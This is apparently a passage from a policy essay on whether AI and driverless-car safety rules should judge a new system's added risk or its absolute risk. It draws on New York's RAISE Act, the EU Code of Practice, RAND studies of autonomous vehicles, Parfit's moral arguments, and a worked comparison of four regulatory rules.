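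The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same exception for public information, word for word. Governor Hochul signed amendments bringing the act into line with California's law on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

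The New York law also states that it does not stop a large developer from arguing that another person, company or factor was responsible for a harm. After a disaster, a developer could therefore raise a marginal-risk defence by arguing that the attacker would have succeeded anyway with somebody else's model. However, the law does not let developers use that argument beforehand to narrow the definition of catastrophic risk.

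### What the EU Code allows

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include chemical and biological attacks, large-scale hacking and loss of control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. The test is absolute, although each company writes and justifies its own criteria.

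The Code allows two comparisons with other models, one for security (protection against theft and unauthorised access) and one for safety. A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning, as in Google DeepMind's policy, is that such a model is hardly worth stealing.

That reasoning is sound if the downloadable model is better at everything that matters. The Code does not specify how to compare a model that is weaker overall but stronger at, for example, virology. A company that relied on average scores could leave a model unprotected even though it was the best available for one dangerous purpose.

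The rules on safety are much tighter. A company can skip some outside checks if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must meet these conditions:

- It does not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
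- It knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know the model in detail. The Code assumes that a company knows its own models this well, but assumes the same for another developer's model only if the company has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.

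These conditions rule out most comparisons with a careless rival. A company rarely has that much information about a competitor's closed model, and a model with unacceptable risks can't serve as a reference. The clause is more useful when a company compares its own models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three models at once, shows that the most capable is safe, and applies similar safeguards to another.

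The benefit is also limited. A company that qualifies does not need independent evaluators to test the model before release, and does not have to give outside researchers free access to it afterwards. It still has to identify the risks, run its own benchmarks and justify the comparison in its report to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or complete the checks it skipped.

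The clause resembles 510(k) clearance because each product can be accepted by comparison with an earlier one, so small increases in risk could add up. But a model that qualified through a comparison can become a reference only if it has also completed a full assessment and its risks were acceptable. That requirement should prevent a gradual decline in safety if companies apply it honestly. The exception for models released before July 2025 offers less protection, since nobody had to assess them under the Code. It matters less every year because new frontier models outscore them.

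Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code seems to permit comparisons with open models for security but is less clear about safety. The uncertainty comes from the acceptance criteria, because companies must define levels of risk by what a model can do but may also add "other suitable metrics", and the Code doesn't expressly forbid them from considering what rivals have released. A company might therefore try to argue that its model's risk is acceptable because the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. The AI Office would have good reason to reject that argument, since the Code's test is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable.

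The AI Act itself contains another comparison, with a baseline that rises as the best models improve. It defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. An older model could in principle leave the category without becoming any safer. This keeps the rules focused on the most advanced models, but a fixed level of capability would suit a danger that depends on what a model can do rather than how it compares with others.

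Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not prove compliance, but the Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed.

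### When a government replaces its own process

US federal agencies use AI for tasks such as deciding benefit claims and choosing whom to inspect. In 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to assess the expected benefits and risks before using AI that could affect people's rights or safety. If an agency couldn't quantify the benefit, it had to show that AI was better suited to the task than the alternatives.

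A 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, replaced those rules. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI and complete an impact assessment before using it, and to stop using any system that doesn't comply unless they obtain a waiver. But neither memorandum requires agencies to compare an AI system's error rate with that of the existing process. An agency can therefore approve a system without finding out whether it makes more mistakes than its caseworkers do.

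## Should safety obligations depend on added risk?

An agency that never compares an AI system with its own caseworkers may reject a system that makes fewer mistakes than they do. Avoiding such rejections is the strongest reason to base safety obligations on added risk, because rejecting a safer system leaves people with the more dangerous process they already have.

### What it costs to wait

RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares letting the public use driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It estimates that waiting would not save lives in the long run under any of the conditions it explored. The estimated effect of waiting ranged from little difference in deaths to more than half a million additional deaths.

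RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) says that the researchers examined 500 scenarios, and describes two of them in detail:

| | Early introduction | Delayed introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, when 10% safer | 2040, when nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

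The difference is 520,000 lives, or about 10,000 a year over 50 years. Very little of it comes from the first cars being 10% safer. If those cars drove 5% of all miles, they would reduce deaths by 0.5%, or about 185 a year at the 2016 level of 37,000. Early introduction saves more lives mainly because the cars spread sooner and keep improving. But a rule that requires only a 10% improvement doesn't oblige anyone to make the cars safer after that.

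The agreement between scenarios is also weaker evidence than it seems. If driverless cars start out safer than people and never get worse, every human-driven mile they replace saves lives. Waiting can then save as many lives only if the cars improve quickly without widespread use, which the report considers implausible, or if people adopt them much faster later. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the model calculates the consequences of a user's assumptions and doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve.

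A bigger difficulty is that a regulator has to know the cars are 10% safer. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used, proving this from deaths with 80% power would take about 51 billion miles of driving. Proving it from injuries would take roughly 725 million miles, but a fleet can reduce injuries without reducing deaths by as much. A regulator who requires only a small improvement may therefore approve cars that are slightly more dangerous than human drivers.

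Kalra did not recommend the lowest threshold, warning that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the report.

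Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the argument for them is stronger than the one Kalra and Groves made in 2017, which was based on a 10% improvement. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the association, which represents US state highway safety officials, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept human drivers' crash record. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes a doctor, Slotkin, who compares Waymo's results to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works too well to keep giving anyone a placebo.

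The comparison with a trial is fair for the size of the benefit, but pedestrians, unlike trial patients, have not agreed to take part. Waymo also chooses where its cars drive, whereas researchers assign patients' treatment at random.

### Why new risks face stricter rules than old ones

Regulators may make the same mistake with many other products. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argued that US law sets standards for old risks but screens new ones. Under a standard, a business can carry on until an agency proves that the risk is too high. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the workplace safety agency had to show a "significant risk" before it could tighten its limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. Under screening, a company must prove that its product is safe before selling it, and an agency can refuse approval simply because it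 doesn't know whether the product is safe.

Agencies also give more weight to the cost of controlling old risks. The Supreme Court approved a limit on cotton dust that the agency estimated would leave 15% of textile workers with a lung disease, because a stricter limit would have cost the industry too much. Huber attributes the difference to politics, since people complain when they lose a product they already use, but those who would have benefited from a new one don't know what they missed.

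Huber thought the underlying mistake was to treat new products as additions to the world's risks when most replace something. His best example is a plastic bottle that US regulators banned because small amounts of a carcinogen leached into the drink. The regulators had no legal power to consider whether it was safer than a glass bottle, although exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year. Huber wanted one agency to regulate all the products that can substitute for one another and use the old product as the benchmark.

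This is a good argument for comparing robotaxis with human drivers. But Huber also claimed that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace, which is too optimistic, as the metal-on-metal hips showed. His argument also assumes that people who can't use a new product will use a more dangerous old one. If a regulator blocks an AI model that would help someone make a weapon, nobody has to go back to a more dangerous product.

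In *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, Gillette and Krier (1990) doubted that agencies would use greater freedom in the public interest. The makers of a risky technology are few and organised, and each has a lot at stake, while the people it might harm are numerous and scattered. Because those people's injuries may also be unlikely or years away, an agency will hear mostly from the makers. Officials can also be too cautious, because they get more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one, but Gillette and Krier expected steady pressure from industry to gradually reduce that caution.

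Their worry applies directly to added risk, because companies usually supply the data and choose the baseline. This is a strong reason for independent comparisons, but it doesn't show that regulators should ignore what a new system would replace.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

One objection to the measure itself is that a system with a lower error rate can still do more harm if people use it much more. The office AI, for example, halved the error rate but made five times as many errors. A regulator can address this by comparing total yearly harm with and without the system, including the harm that the additional people would have suffered without it.

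A comparison of averages also misses how errors cluster. Suppose 10,000 people do a job, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a serious error on any day. Together they make about ten errors a day, and if the errors are independent, they will almost never make more than 30 in a day. Now suppose 10,000 copies of an AI take over. They normally make no errors, but once every 2,000 days on average (about five and a half years), a shared fault causes every copy to make a serious error on the same day. The AI averages five errors a day, which halves the expected harm, but each shared fault causes 10,000 errors in one day, as many as the people would have made in about 2.7 years.

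Even a slight tendency to fail together has a large effect. If n copies each fail with probability p on a given day, and any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the daily number of errors is

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

If 10,000 copies make an average of five errors a day in total, the standard deviation is 2.2 when failures are independent. A correlation of 0.01 between copies raises it to 22, and a perfect correlation raises it to 224, without changing the average.

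Whether the clustering matters depends partly on values. Gillette and Krier report that many experts count 1,000 deaths the same whether they come in one catastrophe or in many small accidents, while the public gives catastrophes extra weight. The Dutch nuclear limit described earlier reflects the public's view, since it in effect weights each accident by the square of the number of people it harms. Under that weighting, the human workers' ten separate errors a day would score 10, and the AI's rare failures would average 50,000 a day (10,000² ÷ 2,000). The AI would then count as 5,000 times as dangerous as the workers, even though it harms half as many people on average.

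Even someone who counts only deaths has a reason to worry about many injuries happening at once. Hospitals can treat ten injured people, but 10,000 in one day may overwhelm them, which makes each injury more likely to be fatal.

However, engineers can also correct a fault in every copy of shared software at once, which nobody can do with 10,000 people. Human errors aren't fully independent either, because people may have the same training or drive on the same icy roads. Companies can also reduce the danger by sending each update to a few copies first. If 1% of the 10,000 copies receive a faulty update and the fault shows up quickly, only 100 copies fail. Testing updates this way won't catch a fault that stays hidden until an unusual event triggers it everywhere. A regulator therefore needs to limit the worst plausible single failure as well as compare averages.

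### Who bears the remaining harm

Suppose human drivers in a city kill 70 people in cars and 30 pedestrians a year, while driverless cars would kill 35 people in cars and 45 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 20%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. Gillette and Krier hold that the distribution of risk matters for reasons of justice, and that people have good reason to object more strongly to risks they didn't choose and can't control.

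Huber answered this kind of objection by arguing that safety agencies should concentrate on reducing total risk and leave its distribution to politicians. He thought an agency with too many goals would be paralysed, and the old risks would continue. But politicians can't deal with a shift in risk that nobody has reported, so companies should at least have to report their results broken down by who was hurt.

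A rule that no group may ever be made worse off would be too strict, because it could block a vaccine that saves thousands of people but has rare side effects. A more reasonable rule would require a company to reduce or justify the harm to any group made worse off before expanding. Waymo's cars don't seem to raise this problem for pedestrians as a whole, since they injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would.

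The existing process may also be a poor standard. Suppose caseworkers wrongly reject 20% of valid benefit claims, an AI would wrongly reject 18%, and a cheap second check would reduce the AI's rate to 8%. Under a rule that only requires the AI to do better than the caseworkers, the regulator would approve it without the check. But if the regulator rejects the AI and the office keeps its old process, claimants are worse off than with the unchecked AI. The regulator's best option is to approve the AI on condition that the office adds the check, much as ALARP requires any safety measure that is worth its cost.

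### How much safer do people want driverless cars to be?

Many people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers before they accept them. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China. One group said whether they would accept various levels of risk from human-driven vehicles, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and the other group did the same for self-driving vehicles. The researchers then compared the levels of risk that equal shares of the two groups would accept. They concluded that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundredth of its current level.

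In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and also analysed less serious crashes. The table shows the average level of safety required of self-driving vehicles, as a multiple of the safety of human-driven vehicles.

| Outcome | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
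| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The ratios are fairly consistent, but the absolute answers are hard to take literally. Half of the South Korean respondents would accept no more than about 1 death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, while the actual figure was 8.5. A regulator who enforced that limit would have to ban ordinary cars. People evidently accept more risk for the benefits of driving than they call acceptable in a survey.

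In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues told 292 Chinese students that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car was as safe as the average human driver. The students were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving car because they trusted it less, rather than because they feared it more. If that holds for other people, a safety record they can check may do more to change their minds than reassurance.

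Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, investigated another explanation, that people overrate their own driving. In their survey of 1,745 Americans, the median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Only 11% would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded safer cars. In a second survey, of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of other US drivers.

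The researchers tried to reduce this overconfidence in an experiment with 1,925 people. Telling participants that most people overrate themselves lowered their average self-ranking from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It made them less demanding of human drivers but had no significant effect on what they demanded of driverless cars. Overconfidence predicts high demands, but it probably isn't their main cause. Shariff and colleagues also caution that people's behaviour may differ from their answers about a technology most of them had never used.

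The demand that self-driving cars be safer than the average human driver is partly sensible. Suppose the worst 10% of drivers cause half of all crashes. The other 90% then have a crash rate 44% below average (0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56). Switching to a self-driving car only 10% safer than average would increase their risk of a crash, even though replacing all drivers with such cars would make the roads safer.

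### Should regulators follow public preferences?

Gillette and Krier argue that what counts as risk is an ethical and political question, which technical experts have no special authority to settle. In the research they review, ordinary people's judgments of how risky something was only loosely matched their own estimates of deaths. People also cared about whether a danger was catastrophic, unfamiliar or involuntary. Experts largely agreed with the public when asked to rate activities on those characteristics, but they left the characteristics out when ranking the risks.

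This is a good reason for regulators to give weight to consent and to the possibility of catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to follow a preference based on a factual mistake, such as overestimating one's own driving ability. Some preferences also lead to worse outcomes even when people have the facts. Shariff and colleagues describe research in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. A person may reasonably make that choice for themselves, but a government that made it for everyone would leave more people unprotected.

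The same distinction applies to robotaxis. Someone who wants a robotaxi five times as safe as a human driver can refuse to ride in anything less safe. A law that imposes that standard on everyone takes away the option of a less safe robotaxi from people whose alternative is riding with a drunk friend. Pedestrians can't opt out of sharing the road with robotaxis or human-driven cars, so the standard for protecting them should be which kind hits fewer of them.

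Four to five times as safe means 75% to 80% less risk, which is close to the 75% threshold in *The Enemy of Good*. A regulator who adopted the public's standard should therefore estimate how many people would die during the wait and publish the figure. Waymo already meets that standard for injuries but has not yet been shown to meet it for deaths, so the conflict is now greater for companies with newer or less proven cars. If a higher threshold prevents the public backlash that Kalra feared, it could save more lives than are lost during the wait, but nobody has measured how likely that is.

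### Does a small contribution carry little responsibility?

A company that compares its AI model with its rivals' models may argue that its model adds little to the total risk, so the company bears little responsibility for that risk. The philosopher Derek Parfit challenged this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, each of 1,000 torturers originally turned one victim's dial through 1,000 tiny steps until the victim was in agony. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's dial by one step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes a noticeable difference to any of them.

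Parfit concluded that each torturer still acts wrongly, because of what they all do together. The New Statesman reports that another philosopher, McMahan, doubts whether causing one person agony is no worse than adding an undetectable amount to the pain of 1,000 people. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore imperceptible harms to large numbers, but found his main arguments for this "highly questionable".

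For many AI risks, a company can't call its contribution small just because it adds little risk for each person. If a release raises everyone's yearly chance of death by 1 in 100 million, nobody will notice the change in their own risk, but across 8 billion people it comes to 80 deaths a year.

The harder case is when the contribution really is zero. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. None of the five companies protected the worker, and each can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill even if it had taken precautions. Yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable, without requiring proof that the harm would have been avoided "but for" each company's conduct.

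Without this rule, all five companies would escape liability because the others were negligent too, and the worker would get nothing. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar liability, though they don't offer a full legal analysis. The risk of liability may be greatest for a company that recognises a danger, adopts safeguards and then weakens them because a competitor has weaker ones, since it would struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

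Parfit had discussed a similar case, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, observes that Parfit's argument for judging such acts together rests mainly on intuitions about cases like this. Parfit later changed his mind, arguing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that a person deciding how to act never needs to appeal to the group's combined effects. They should do whatever has the best expected effects, given what they have reason to believe about everyone else.

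This later view lets a company take its rivals into account, but only as far as the evidence allows. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people, and a company is 90% sure that the attacker would succeed with a rival's model anyway. If the company gives the attacker enough help to succeed, it still adds 1,000 expected deaths, because there is a 10% chance that the attack would otherwise have failed.

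Parfit also distinguished between what one person should do and what a group should do together. One person treats other people's actions as part of the circumstances, but a group deciding together does not treat its own members' actions that way. Each member can therefore do the best they can, given what the others do, while the group does worse than it could have. Similarly, a company acting alone may have to include its rivals' models in the baseline, but a government that can regulate all the companies should compare the total risk with what it would be if all their models had better safeguards.

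### Four rules on one case

The choice of rule can matter more than how strict it sounds. Suppose people doing some job cause 100 serious harms a year. Companies then propose the following, in this order:

1. An AI system that replaces all of those people and causes 70 harms a year.
2. A large new AI service that replaces nothing and causes 40.
3. Five small AI services, one after another, that replace nothing and cause 8 each.

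A relative rule lets a system add up to 10 harms a year to the total just before its release, while an absolute rule lets each system cause up to 50 a year itself. A regulator could also require both tests, or apply the relative test and cap the total at the original 100.

| Rule | Replacement | Large service | Small services | Final harms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative only | Allowed | Refused | Five allowed | 110 |
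| Absolute only | Refused | Allowed | Five allowed | 180 |
| Both required | Refused | Refused | Five allowed | 140 |
| Relative with a cumulative cap | Allowed | Refused | Three allowed | 94 |

Requiring both tests leads to 30 more harms a year than requiring only the relative one, because it keeps the more dangerous human process in place. That difference would disappear if the absolute limit were 80, because the replacement would then pass and both policies would lead to 110 harms a year. Neither absolute limit would stop the small services, because each one is well within it and only the cap applies to them together.

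The cap is also flawed because it excludes the fourth small service for coming later, even though that service is no more dangerous than the first three. Huber criticised this bias against newcomers. A regulator could reduce it by letting a new company in if somebody cuts enough harm elsewhere. The fourth service would bring the total to 102, so the existing companies would have to prevent two harms a year before it could enter.

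A cap fixed at 100 also lets new services offset most of the safety gain from the replacement. Lowering the cap to 80 after the replacement arrived would leave room for only one small service, bringing the total to 78. Whether that is better depends on how much the services are worth to their users, which none of the four rules includes.

A cap on total risk also requires someone to measure that total. Governments can count road deaths, but they can't measure the chance that AI helps someone cause a pandemic. For such risks, a regulator could track how much better people perform on stand-in tasks with all available AI models than with the technology of 2023. It could then require stronger safeguards from every developer once the improvement passes a fixed limit.
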